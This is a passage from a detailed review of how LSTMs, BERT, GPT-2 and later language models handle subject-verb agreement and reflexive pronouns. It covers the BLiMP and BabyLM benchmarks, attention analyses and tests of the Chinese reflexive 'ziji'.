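The ordinary LSTM was better in all five short conditions, and the ON-LSTM was better in three of the five long ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that 650 units may be too few to hold information about both short and long dependencies well. Rajpal and Low (2019), in *A Unifying Framework of Bilinear LSTMs*, kept the grouping and averaged the scores by number of pairs. On short agreement, the LSTM scored 85% and the ON-LSTM 81%. On long agreement, the LSTM scored 57% and the ON-LSTM 60%. Their own network, which multiplies the current word's values by those of the previous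 state when it sets its gates, scored 83% on short agreement and 62% on long.

The grouping mixes length with interference, so it can't show that the ON-LSTM remembers over longer distances. Long coordination has the most words between subject and verb, yet both networks score higher on it than on any other condition in the long group. It has no second noun that varies in number, and its first verb ("writes") repeats the subject's number before the tested verb. The short group also contains interference. In the average of Rajpal and Low, 94% of the short pairs test verbs inside object relative clauses, where the subject is right next to its verb but the first noun of the sentence can mislead the network.

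The ON-LSTM beat the ordinary LSTM only in relative clauses and tied with it in long coordination, which suggests that its advantage is not a matter of distance. It may be less easily misled by a noun inside a clause, but testing this requires separate scores for matching and mismatching nouns, as in Marvin and Linzen's breakdown. The gains are also only 3 to 6 points, smaller than some differences between two ordinary LSTMs with the same size and settings. Shen and colleagues' LSTM scored 11 points higher than Marvin and Linzen's across prepositional phrases and 13 points higher in long coordination, although it was tested on regenerated sentences that were not identical to the original set.

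### Training on ungrammatical examples

Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, asked how much better an LSTM does when its training includes errors labelled as errors. They admitted that higher scores would not be surprising, because this training teaches the distinction that the test measures. They wanted to find out what an LSTM still cannot do after such direct help.

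They began with a better ordinary LSTM, which had three layers of 1,150 units but about as many parameters as the 2018 network because it used shorter word vectors. They also trained it on separate sentences instead of continuous documents, which matches how the test presents its items. This network scored 92.6% on agreement across prepositional phrases, compared with 57% for Marvin and Linzen's, so the 2018 results underestimated what an LSTM can learn from plain text.

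An even smaller network gave similar results. In *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM with 200 units on the much smaller set of sentences from the 2016 agreement study. Across prepositional phrases, it was right 96% of the time when its vocabulary included the word that distinguishes the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one. On all pairs it scored 76%. That word was missing from its vocabulary in 24% of the template examples, so the network had no basis for choosing.

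Noji and Takamura made their ungrammatical examples from the Wikipedia training text. A program found every present-tense verb and switched its number, so that "An industrial park with several companies is located" also yielded a version with "are". It treated reflexive pronouns in the same way. They then compared four ways of using these errors, each of which adds a penalty to ordinary next-word training:

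- **Verb number.** The network also predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in the work of Enguehard and colleagues. It never sees the wrong form.
- **Unlikelihood.** The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the wrong word, so it grows as the wrong word becomes more probable.
- **Sentence margin.** The log probability of the correct sentence must exceed that of the wrong one by a set margin, δ.
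- **Word margin.** The same requirement applies to the two words at the point of the error.

For the last method, the penalty is

max(0, δ − (log P(right word | c) − log P(wrong word | c)))

where c is the beginning that both sentences share. With δ = 10, the value that worked best, a network that makes the right verb e³ (about 20) times as probable as the wrong one has a gap of 3 and a penalty of 7. The penalty disappears only when the right verb is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable. The table gives the percentage correct in the five long conditions, averaged over five training runs except in the first row.

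| Network | Long coordination | Prepositional phrase | Subject relative | Object relative | Object relative, no "that" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Marvin and Linzen | 61.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 78.6 |
| Better LSTM | 82.2 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 84.5 | 75.7 | 49.5 |
| With verb number | 83.9 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 78.6 | 49.6 |
| With unlikelihood | 90.0 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 50.3 |
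| With sentence margin | 94.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 | 56.4 |
| With word margin | 99.0 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 93.7 | 89.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the improvement since 2018 came from the better ordinary LSTM, before any training on errors. The word margin removed nearly all remaining mistakes in long coordination and across prepositional phrases and subject relative clauses, and raised perplexity by only about one point. It also brought agreement accuracy inside object relative clauses to 99.9%. Training the model to predict the verb's number helped little, so training on the wrong word seems to matter. Accuracy on reflexive pronouns across a relative clause did not improve, even though the training included errors in reflexives.

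Agreement across object relative clauses remained the weakest result. These clauses are rarer than subject relative clauses, with 106,558 in the training text against 373,186, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from. To test this, Noji and Takamura parsed 30 million more Wikipedia sentences and added as many as 680,000 that contain an object relative clause, which made these clauses more than twice as common as subject relative clauses. On sentences with the same words as the subject-relative test, accuracy rose to 97.1% at best, still short of the 99.8% for subject relative clauses. They took this as a sign that LSTMs have some built-in difficulty with object relative clauses, perhaps a limit on memory. But the remaining gap is under three points, so the difficulty is much milder than the 50% accuracy reported in 2018 suggested.

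The network could have memorised the right form of each verb instead of learning a general rule for agreement. Noji and Takamura tested this by removing all errors involving verbs that appear in the test, and then, separately, all errors in one construction at a time. Accuracy fell only a little in most cases. It fell by about 10 points in long coordination, but mainly in sentences with "like" or "likes", and without those sentences it stayed at 98% or above. Object relative clauses were again the exception, because removing errors in that construction lowered accuracy more than removing the test verbs did.

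This method requires someone to decide in advance which errors to show the network. Wick and colleagues instead generated the bad examples with a trigram model fitted to the training text. The resulting sentences make sense only a few words at a time, and an LSTM was trained to give them low probability. On the 2016 test sentences, the error rate of a 1,500-unit LSTM fell from 12.9% to 7.0% with five attractors but rose from 0.7% to 1.2% with none, because neighbouring words are a good guide when the subject is close to its verb. The penalty hardly helped on the templates, where the 200-unit LSTM's average accuracy over all conditions was 72% with ordinary training, 73% with a light penalty on the trigram sentences and 62% with the heaviest.

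## Transformers on the agreement tests

In the first comparison of transformers and LSTMs on agreement, the LSTM did better, although attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier word and so ought to make long dependencies easier for it. In 2018, Tran and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the 2016 Wikipedia sentences, searching the same range of sizes and learning rates for the best version of each. The LSTM was more accurate whether the networks learned to predict the next word or only the verb's number. Its lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of attractors.

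They suggested that an LSTM has to learn sentence structure because it must compress everything it has read into one list of numbers. The transformer's errors might come from how it attends to the subject. In the network trained on verb number, some attention heads in the upper layers often gave their largest weight to the subject, but less often the further back the subject was.

The gap was small in later work. In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020), an LSTM reached 95.1% accuracy on the 2016 data and a transformer 94.2%. A smaller transformer had the lowest perplexity of the four networks tested, but both LSTMs were still more accurate. *Universal Transformers* (2018) introduced a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. It averaged 99.2%, matching the best published LSTM, which also used attention. The error rate could still be much higher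 on sentences with an attractor. Only about 5% of the 2016 sentences contain one, so if all the errors fell on those, the error rate there would be about 15%.

### Hiding the verb from BERT

Goldberg, one of the three researchers behind the 2016 study, also expected a network based purely on attention to do badly. Goldberg tested one such network, BERT, using two published versions, Base and Large, without further training. Because BERT learns by filling in hidden words, Goldberg gave it the whole sentence with only the verb hidden, instead of cutting the sentence off before the verb. For "The game that the guard hates is/*are bad", BERT was correct if it scored "is" above "are".

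On the Wikipedia sentences, both versions of BERT were right 96% to 97% of the time, and their accuracy was at most one percentage point lower with four attractors than with one. The network that Linzen and colleagues trained directly on verb number was wrong in 17.6% of sentences with four attractors. On the English nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, BERT Base scored 83% and BERT Large 80%, compared with 74% for the LSTM.

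The next table gives the percentage correct in the five long conditions of Marvin and Linzen's templates. It also includes the better LSTM that Noji and Takamura trained on ordinary text in 2020.

| Condition | LSTM of Marvin and Linzen | LSTM of Noji and Takamura | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long coordination | 61 | 82.2 | 98 | 97 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 57 | 92.6 | 85 | 85 |
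| Across a subject relative clause | 56 | 91.5 | 84 | 85 |
| Across an object relative clause | 50 | 84.5 | 89 | 85 |
| The same without "that" | 52 | 75.7 | 86 | 81 |

BERT did worse than the 2018 LSTM in only two agreement conditions, both short. In sentential complements ("The bankers knew the officer smiles"), BERT scored 83% to 86% and the LSTM 99%. In short coordination, BERT was 1 to 4 points behind. Goldberg suspected that the LSTM's high scores there came from overfitting to particular constructions. The larger and smaller versions of BERT were each ahead in four of the ten agreement conditions, so the larger one was not reliably better.

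Goldberg warned that these numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. BERT can use the words after the verb, which an LSTM reading from left to right cannot. Those words sometimes show whether the verb should be singular or plural, as "antiques" does in "The keys to the cabinet are antiques". Goldberg therefore removed all the Wikipedia and treebank items with "is" or "are", but other clues remain in natural sentences, such as a later "their" that refers back to the subject.

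BERT also learned from more text, a mixture of books and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia text may have included the 2016 test sentences, so the nonce and template results are safer evidence. Goldberg had to drop every item unless both verb forms were single entries in BERT's vocabulary. That removed 23,368 of the 152,300 template pairs, including all those with "swims".

The results refute the expectation that a network without recurrence would fail on agreement, but they are much weaker evidence that transformers are better at it than LSTMs. Noji and Takamura's LSTM, which had no access to the words after the verb, outscored both versions of BERT on agreement across prepositional phrases and subject relative clauses. Most of the gap in the 2019 comparison was therefore due to a weak LSTM.

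### BLiMP

By 2019 each group of researchers had its own sentences, scoring method and models, which made results hard to compare. Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP to test many kinds of grammatical contrast in the same way. Like Marvin and Linzen, they generated sentences from templates, but with a vocabulary of over 3,000 words instead of a few dozen. They labelled each word with its grammatical and semantic properties so that the program generating the sentences could choose suitable subjects and objects for each verb. Odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" still occur, but both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

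To check the pairs, they then had twenty English speakers in the United States each judge five pairs from every set, choosing the more acceptable sentence in each pair. A set stayed in the benchmark only if the majority agreed with the intended answer on at least four of the five pairs. Two sets failed and 67 passed. Overall, the majority's choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

Six of the 67 sets test subject-verb agreement. Four have no attractor and cover regular and irregular plurals. The other two have an attractor, one in a phrase ("The sisters of Cheryl bake/*bakes") and one in a relative clause ("The sisters who met Cheryl bake/*bakes"). Warstadt and colleagues scored four models by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. One was the English LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues, and another was Transformer-XL, a transformer trained on a similar amount of Wikipedia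 text.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Subject-verb agreement | All 67 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 3.1 billion | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| LSTM | 83 million | 80.1% | 69.8% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | 76.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | about 8 billion | 89.0% | 81.5% |

GPT-2 came within two points of individual people on subject-verb agreement, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when an attractor intervened, and the LSTM's fell by 20. Transformer-XL's fell by only 5 points, from a lower starting point. If the drop compares the two attractor sets with the other four, the scores in the table imply that GPT-2 was right about 96% of the time without an attractor and 74% with one, and Transformer-XL about 78% and 73%. GPT-2's lead over Transformer-XL would then come mostly from sentences without an attractor.

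Transformer-XL's low score also depends partly on the scoring method. The model did much better on agreement when Warstadt and colleagues compared probabilities only at the verb, because the words after the verb often reversed the model's preference.

Both transformers split words into pieces, so they could have used the final "-s" of regular plurals. But on the sets without attractors, they scored less than 1.3 points lower on irregular nouns than on regular ones, which shows that they were not simply matching endings.

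#### The effect of training size

To measure the effect of training set size, Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on samples of 125,000 to 64 million tokens, with five random samples of each size. The two architectures improved in similar ways, but accuracy rose much faster on some parts of grammar than on others. Each doubling of the training text raised the LSTM's accuracy by about 4.3 points on agreement between determiner and noun ("that chair/*chairs"), but by only 0.4 points on islands. Islands are restrictions on how questions can be formed, as in "*Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?"

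Warstadt and colleagues extended these lines and estimated that both models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest parts of the benchmark. Their own results for GPT-2 cast doubt on that estimate. GPT-2 was trained on about 80 times as much text as Transformer-XL, a little over six doublings, which should have added two or three points on islands. It scored 70.6% on them, against 48.4% for Transformer-XL. GPT-2 also differs in size and kind of training text, but size alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since four versions with 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters had almost the same overall score. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the amount of training text was the main influence on a model's score.

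### The factorial test suites of 2020

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different kind of test. Its 34 suites have only 20 to 30 items each, but most items come in four versions, made by applying neither, either or both of two changes to a sentence. A model passes an item only if its surprisal at the critical words satisfies several inequalities.

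One suite uses sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" removes the ambiguity, and so does adding "who was". A model passes if:

- "found" is less surprising after "The child forgotten in the chaos" than after "The child kicked in the chaos";
- "found" is less surprising after "The child who was kicked in the chaos" than after "The child kicked in the chaos"; and
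- switching from "kicked" to "forgotten" helps less when "who was" is present, because the sentence is then already clear.

The suites' average chance level is about 25%, half that of a minimal pair. To pass a joint agreement item, a model must, for example, prefer "swims" after a singular subject and "swim" after the matching plural one. A model that always favours singular verbs fails every joint item, but scores 50% when the pairs are scored separately.

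The researchers trained four types of neural network and a 5-gram model on four sets of news text, ranging from 1 million to 42 million tokens. The networks were an ordinary LSTM, an ON-LSTM, the GPT-2 architecture and a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which learns to predict a sentence's words together with its syntax tree. Across these models, architecture affected scores more than the amount of text did. The RNNG matched the average score of an ordinary recurrent network trained on about 100 times as much text.

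The RNNG also shows that a model with worse perplexity can do better on grammar. On the largest corpus, its perplexity was 69.6 and the LSTM's was 57.1, but the RNNG did clearly better on the test suites.

The transformer's results were less stable. GPT-2 models trained on the two smaller corpora had the worst syntactic scores of all the neural networks, while those trained on the two larger ones had the best, matching the published GPT-2 with less than 1% of its training text. However, all of these models split words into pieces using a vocabulary built from the published model's much larger corpus, which gave them some information from outside their own training text. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 on whole words, its perplexity stayed good but its syntactic score dropped sharply.

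The results from the 2020 suites differ from BLiMP's partly because the models were trained on different amounts of text. The controlled models in the suites had at most 42 million tokens, while GPT-2's advantage on BLiMP came from training on billions. Agreement was also the only area of the suites where the amount of text clearly mattered, with models trained on a million tokens doing poorly.

### Larger models and child-sized training data

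BLiMP scores have risen less from GPT-2 to much larger models than they did from the LSTM to GPT-2. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture on web text. It scored 74.8% over all 67 sets with 100 million training tokens and 80.1% with 10 billion. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2%. It also scored 99.0% on Jumelet and colleagues' English agreement pairs, so most of its BLiMP errors are probably outside agreement.

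Comparing sentence probabilities may understate some of the models' progress. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 open models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, all of which scored above chance on BLiMP. They also fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal values and compared its scores for the two sentences in each pair. This was less accurate than comparing probabilities in the smallest models, but more accurate in some larger ones, by up to 6.9 points.

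Small models have caught up with large ones on the overall score. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, closer to the amount a child hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The best model, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. It scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, slightly above Llama 3's score in the other study. The best model trained only on next-word prediction, a GPT-2, scored 75% after 100 million words.

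Models that learn to fill in hidden words did better throughout the comparison, and they also led the 2025 round of the challenge, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). As with BERT, part of the advantage may come from using the words on both sides of a gap. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced that GPT-BERT would remain the organisers' baseline for 2026. The best English score posted in the 2026 round by 6 May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

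These models' training only loosely resembles a child's. Bazin and colleagues point out that the models go through their text several times, often up to ten, and that transcribed speech made up only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text. The kind of text had no consistent effect. GPT-2 models trained on either 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia text had the same BLiMP score.

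An overall score can also hide weak agreement. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2, trained on 100 million tokens, scored 84% to 90% on the four agreement sets without attractors and 77.5% with an attractor in a phrase. Ten versions of the model, each with a little synthetic text added to its training, scored between 53.5% and 59.5% with an attractor in a relative clause. Small transformers thus still have the difficulty that Marvin and Linzen reported for LSTMs in 2018.

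Agreement can be even harder to learn from a small amount of text in other languages. In *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, six small models of the GPT-2 and GPT-BERT types scored between 50.8% and 72.9% on subject-verb agreement. Two fully trained Romanian models scored 96.0% and 98.4%, and people scored 95.7%.

### Failures that remain in large models

Transformers no longer generally fail at agreement in nested clauses, as GPT-2 did in the experiments of Lakretz and colleagues. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers gave two models of different sizes a prompt before the test sentences. The larger model outperformed people on almost all of the nested structures, and both models improved considerably when the prompt contained eight examples. The GPT-2 models received no examples, so the two tests differ in method as well as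 in model size.

Low scores on BLiMP persist in narrower constructions. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored near chance on one set of reflexives and one set of islands. It scored 57.6% on pairs such as "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" and "*There is each book disturbing Margaret", and 63.8% on one set of NPIs.

Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether such failures come from a lack of examples. For each of the nine sets on which their small GPT-2 scored below chance, they replaced 1% of the training text with synthetic documents that contained the construction. This supplied only about 3,000 relevant sentences per set. Accuracy rose by 12 to 49 points on eight of the nine sets, although two of them stayed below chance. On the set with "there", it rose from 23.4% to 51.8%. A control model trained with 1% unrelated synthetic text scored 12.6% on that set, so the gain came from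 the added examples.

Performance did not improve on the ninth set, in which a relative clause separates the reflexive from its antecedent. The experiment covered only a small model, so it does not show whether more examples would fix the same errors in Llama 3, which was trained on over 100,000 times as much text.

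## Reflexive pronouns and their antecedents

In English, the antecedent of a reflexive pronoun must be in the same clause as the pronoun, c-command it, and match it in number and gender. In most test sentences the antecedent is the subject of the clause, so a model must identify the same noun to choose "himself" as to choose the verb form. Renduchintala and Bhatia could not improve performance with extra examples when a relative clause came between the pronoun and its antecedent.

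Reflexives still add to what subject-verb agreement shows. They have gender as well as number and, unlike verb forms, they refer to somebody. They are also optional. A subject must have a verb, but "The author injured" can continue with "himself", "a friend" or almost any other noun phrase.

The English test depends on past-tense verbs having the same form after singular and plural subjects. In "The author that the guards like injured himself/*themselves", for example, "injured" gives no clue to the right pronoun. Mueller and colleagues point out that this does not hold in other languages. In French, "s'est blessé" (singular) and "se sont blessés" (plural) also have different verb forms. The German pronoun "sich" is the same in the singular and the plural, so only the verb can be wrong.

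### Results on the 2018 templates

Marvin and Linzen combined ten subjects with seven past-tense verbs and tested their LSTMs on three reflexive conditions. Goldberg later ran BERT on the same pairs. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Condition | Example | Pairs | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | BERT Base | BERT Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The senators embarrassed themselves/*herself | 280 | 83 | 86 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
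| In a sentential complement | The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself/*themselves | 3,360 | 86 | 83 | 89 | 86 | 91 |
| Across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself/*themselves | 22,400 | 55 | 56 | 80 | 76 | 87 |

The LSTM scored 11 points lower on simple reflexives than on simple verb agreement, although only one word separates the pronoun from its antecedent. Most of the errors involved "herself", which the network with supertag training got right only 49% of the time, compared with 100% for "himself" and "themselves".

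Marvin and Linzen offer two explanations for the errors with "herself". The word is much rarer in text than the other two pronouns, so the network may not have reliably learned that it is singular. The network may instead have learned a gender bias that makes "herself" improbable after a word such as "surgeon", in which case the error would not be about grammar. The scoring method makes both problems worse because it compares "herself" with a different, more frequent word. The templates also count "The author injured themselves" as an error, though some English speakers use "they" for one person of unknown gender.

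Neither explanation accounts for the low scores across a relative clause. The supplement to the 2018 paper breaks these scores down by whether each noun is singular or plural. For each combination it gives two accuracies on the same sentences, such as (0.10, 0.09), the first for the ordinary LSTM and the second for the supertag-trained LSTM. The last column below is calculated from the ordinary LSTM's accuracy.

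| Subject | Noun in the relative clause | LSTM correct | LSTM with supertags correct | How often the LSTM preferred "themselves" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 82% | 75% | 18% |
| Singular | Plural | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| Plural | Singular | 33% | 45% | 33% |
| Plural | Plural | 93% | 94% | 93% |

After "The author that the security guards like injured", the LSTM preferred "themselves" nine times out of ten. Making the noun in the relative clause plural raised the preference for "themselves" by 60 to 72 points, and making the subject plural raised it by only 3 to 15. The LSTM mostly made the pronoun agree with the nearest noun, which cannot be its antecedent. Supertag training, which had improved verb agreement across subject relative clauses by 18 points, hardly helped.

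A distracting noun before the antecedent lowered accuracy much less. In "The mechanics said the author hurt himself", where the antecedent is the nearest noun, the LSTM was right 71% of the time, compared with 80% when "mechanic" was singular.

### Job nouns and gender stereotypes

Gender is a second way to test whether a model links the pronoun to the right noun. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* used 30 job nouns strongly associated with men or women in US labour statistics. The researchers first checked whether two LSTMs had learned the stereotypes by comparing the surprisal of "himself" and "herself" in sentences such as "The lumberjack cut himself" and "The hairdresser washed herself". A very large LSTM trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark had learned them. The English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues showed no reliable effect, so the researchers could not use it for the next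 step.

They then put a second job noun between the subject and the pronoun:

- The lumberjack who is related to the soldier cut himself/herself.
- The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut himself/herself.

The second noun should not affect the pronoun's surprisal, because it is outside the binding domain, the part of the sentence that must contain the antecedent. But "herself" was less surprising after "hairdresser" than after "soldier", even though only "lumberjack" can be the antecedent. When the subject's stereotype did not match the pronoun, a matching noun in the relative clause lowered surprisal as much as a matching subject did.

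This matches the attraction in the templates, but gender stereotypes are a weaker test than number. "The lumberjack cut herself" is a grammatical sentence about a woman, so the experiment measures an association, not a preference for grammatical sentences. "Hairdresser" might also make feminine words more likely anywhere nearby, whether or not the network treats the hairdresser as the antecedent. A network with no gender stereotypes would show no effect, however well it had learned the grammar.

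### Transformers and stricter criteria

On reflexives across relative clauses, BERT was 76% to 80% accurate, compared with 55% for the 2018 LSTM. BERT's access to the words after the gap hardly matters for reflexives, since the pronoun is the last word in the template sentences. Both versions of BERT were still 9 points less accurate on these reflexives than on verb agreement across an object relative clause.

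*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* removes the problem of pronoun frequency. Its six reflexive suites cover "himself" and "herself", each with the second noun in a prepositional phrase, a subject relative clause or an object relative clause. They compare the same pronoun after two different beginnings, and a model passes an item only if it gets both numbers right:

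P(herself | The author next to the senators hurt) > P(herself | The authors next to the senator hurt)

P(themselves | The authors next to the senator hurt) > P(themselves | The author next to the senators hurt)

A model that always matched the nearest noun would score zero. The paper groups these suites with four NPI suites. Most of the networks did poorly on this group, including both LSTMs from the job-noun experiment. The published GPT-2 models did best. Architecture had little effect on this group, though it mattered a great deal elsewhere in the paper. The researchers suggest that this may be because reflexives and NPIs are optional, so a model cannot reliably predict that one will appear.

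Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021), in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, adapted four of these suites and scored the singular and plural halves separately. The four models, which included GPT-2, did worse on the singular only when the pronoun was "herself", whereas people leaned towards the plural with either gender. Some feminine items have antecedents such as "queen", where no stereotype counts against "herself", which suggests the models had learned that pronoun less well. However, other items have antecedents such as "lawyer", where a stereotype could play a part.

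Two of BLiMP's sets test only whether the pronoun matches its antecedent, and seven test the same-clause and c-command requirements, which linguists call Principle A. The table shows the two matching sets and five of the Principle A sets, with scores from Warstadt and colleagues.

| Tested | Example | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Katherine can't help herself/*himself | 88 | 91 | 99 | 96 |
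| Number | Many teenagers were helping themselves/*herself | 95 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| C-command | A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves/*herself | 59 | 61 | – | 86 |
| Same clause | Carlos said that Lori helped him/*himself | 98 | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Same clause | Mark imagines Erin might admire herself/*himself | 68 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Same clause | Nancy could say every guy hides himself / *Every guy could say Nancy hides himself | 55 | 60 | 82 | 83 |
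| Reflexive moved forward | It's herself who Karen criticized/*who criticized Karen | 46 | 38 | 37 | 78 |

The dash replaces a published score of 100% that probably belongs to a different set. The other two networks scored about 60% on the c-command set, and they scored 87% and 95% on an easier set where GPT-2's published score is only 73%.

GPT-2 averaged 99.6% on the two matching sets, where most sentences have only one candidate noun, but 80.1% on the seven structural ones. One of the structural sets is easy even for a 5-gram model, which scored 95% on sentences like "Carlos said that Lori helped him/*himself", presumably because "him" is far more common than "himself". The set in the last row may be unfairly hard, because its ungrammatical version contains a subject relative clause, which is much more common in English than an object relative clause. GPT-2's below-chance score of 37%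 on that set could therefore reflect word order more than anything it had learned about reflexives.

### Where BERT's attention goes

A transformer's attention weights might show directly which noun it links to the pronoun. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, measured how much attention BERT Base gave to each candidate noun phrase when it processed the reflexive. They generated 10,000 sentences for each of eight patterns, averaged the weights over the attention heads in each layer, and calculated a confusion score:

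confusion = −log₂ (attention to the true antecedent ÷ attention to all candidates)

The score is 0 if all of this attention goes to the antecedent, 1 if two candidates share it equally, and about 1.6 if three do. In "The lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", the average score was 0.99, which corresponds to an even split between the lord and the prince. Replacing "prince" with "princess", which gender also rules out as the antecedent, lowered the score only to 0.89, with about 54% of the attention on the lord.

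The position of the second noun had little effect on the confusion score. In "The lord could comfort the wizard by himself", the wizard is a possible antecedent of "himself", and the score was 1.01. In another sentence, the prince is not a possible antecedent but received almost as much attention. Confusion fell slightly from lower to higher layers, and was slightly greater when the second noun was in a grammatically possible position. Lin and colleagues concluded that BERT's attention is sensitive to sentence structure but does not represent reflexive dependencies accurately.

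Their averages over 12 heads may hide a more precise mechanism, because averaging would dilute the effect of a specialised head. Yao and colleagues found one such head in Pythia, which carried most of the number information for verbs. BERT also chose the right pronoun in 80% of the template sentences with a relative clause, so its output must depend on something these nearly even averages don't show.

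### Matching is not reference

A correct answer on any of these pairs shows that a model prefers a pronoun with the right number or gender, but not that it interprets "The manager doubted himself" to mean that the same manager is both doubting and being doubted. A network could store the subject's number and use it for both the verb and the pronoun without representing who did what to whom. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found some overlap between the units that models use for the two kinds of agreement, which is consistent with such a shortcut.

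Minimal pairs of English sentences cannot easily test the rules for ordinary pronouns and names, because the words often don't show who is being referred to. For example, "John hurt him" is grammatical if "him" refers to somebody else and ungrammatical if it refers to John. For this reason, Warstadt and colleagues left these rules out of BLiMP.

One alternative is to train a network to output the meaning of a sentence. For "Alice sees herself", the right output is SEE(ALICE, ALICE). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 1998 that recurrent networks could not learn this kind of identity rule. *Sequence-to-Sequence Networks Learn the Meaning of Reflexive Anaphora* (2020) found that newer architectures could learn one.

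*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) tested which rule networks learn for finding a reflexive's antecedent. The training sentences had either a reflexive or a subject with a prepositional phrase, but never both, so they were consistent with two rules: the antecedent is the subject, or it is the noun just before the verb. All the networks reached a median accuracy of 100% on new sentences of the same kinds. On sentences like "Alice near Claire sees herself", where the rules give different answers, transformers and a recurrent network similar to the LSTM overwhelmingly treated the noun before the verb as the antecedent. The networks were trained only on a small artificial language, so the result concerns the rule they learn when the evidence is ambiguous, whereas ordinary text contains sentences that distinguish the two rules.

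### The Chinese reflexive "ziji"

In Mandarin Chinese, the reflexive "ziji" ("self") has no number or gender, so matching these features cannot identify its antecedent. The antecedent can also be outside the reflexive's clause. "Jack knew that Mary trusted ziji" can mean that Mary trusted herself or that she trusted Jack. Other words in the sentence can rule out one of the readings.

Yang (2025), in *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface*, tested 21 models on these restrictions with 240 constructed sentences. Since "ziji" does not reveal its antecedent, Yang put each sentence into a conditional that spells out a reading. A model chooses between "If Jack knew that Mary trusted ziji, then Mary trusted herself" and the same sentence ending in "then Mary trusted him". For most models, Yang took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, because perplexity corrects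 for the different lengths. Yang instead prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to pick the more natural sentence. The table gives the percentage of readings that agree with the linguistic literature.

| Restriction | Example and antecedent | People | Chinese BERT | Largest Chinese GPT-2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The antecedent is animate | Jack said that this book deceived ziji (Jack) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
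| The verb describes something people do to themselves | Jack said that Mary reflected on ziji (Mary) | 100 | 5 | 100 | 65 |
| The verb describes something people do to others | Jack said that Mary flattered ziji (Jack) | 97.5 | 100 | 0 | 97.5 |
| "I" or "you" blocks a more distant antecedent | Jack knew that I trusted ziji (I) | 92.5 | 22.5 | 90 | 27.5 |
| The antecedent is a subject | Jack told her ziji's grade (Jack) | 87.5 | 37.5 | 60 | 50 |

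In the two rows about verbs, Chinese BERT almost always chose the more distant noun and GPT-2 always chose the nearer one, so each was nearly perfect on one type of verb and nearly always wrong on the other. An average over the two types would have been close to 50% for both models, as it was for the 2018 LSTM on object relative clauses. GPT-2 no longer preferred the nearer noun when that noun was a book, so it had learned that the antecedent must be animate.

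The row about "I" needs a similar check, because a model that prefers the nearer noun gets those sentences right even if it hasn't learned the restriction. Yang therefore replaced "I" with "he" or "she", which makes both readings possible. People chose the nearer noun in 17.5% of these ambiguous sentences and in 92.5% of those with "I". Chinese BERT's rate rose only from 15% to 22.5%. CPM-Generate, a Chinese next-word model with 2.6 billion parameters, went from 50% to 100%, and Yang considers it the only model that learned the restriction.

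Yang also collected 320 sentences from a Chinese corpus, 240 of which follow the patterns above. Yang replaced "ziji" in these sentences with a form meaning "himself", "herself" or "myself", so that the model's choice of form shows which antecedent it picks. Eighteen of the 21 models averaged higher on these sentences than on the constructed ones, and GPT-4o reached 99%, the same as people. Yang suspects that some of the sentences were in GPT-4o's training data, since most come from literature. GPT-4o's answers also changed with the order of the two options in the prompt, so neither its 99% here nor its 68.5% on the constructed sentences is a firm measure of how well it interprets "ziji".

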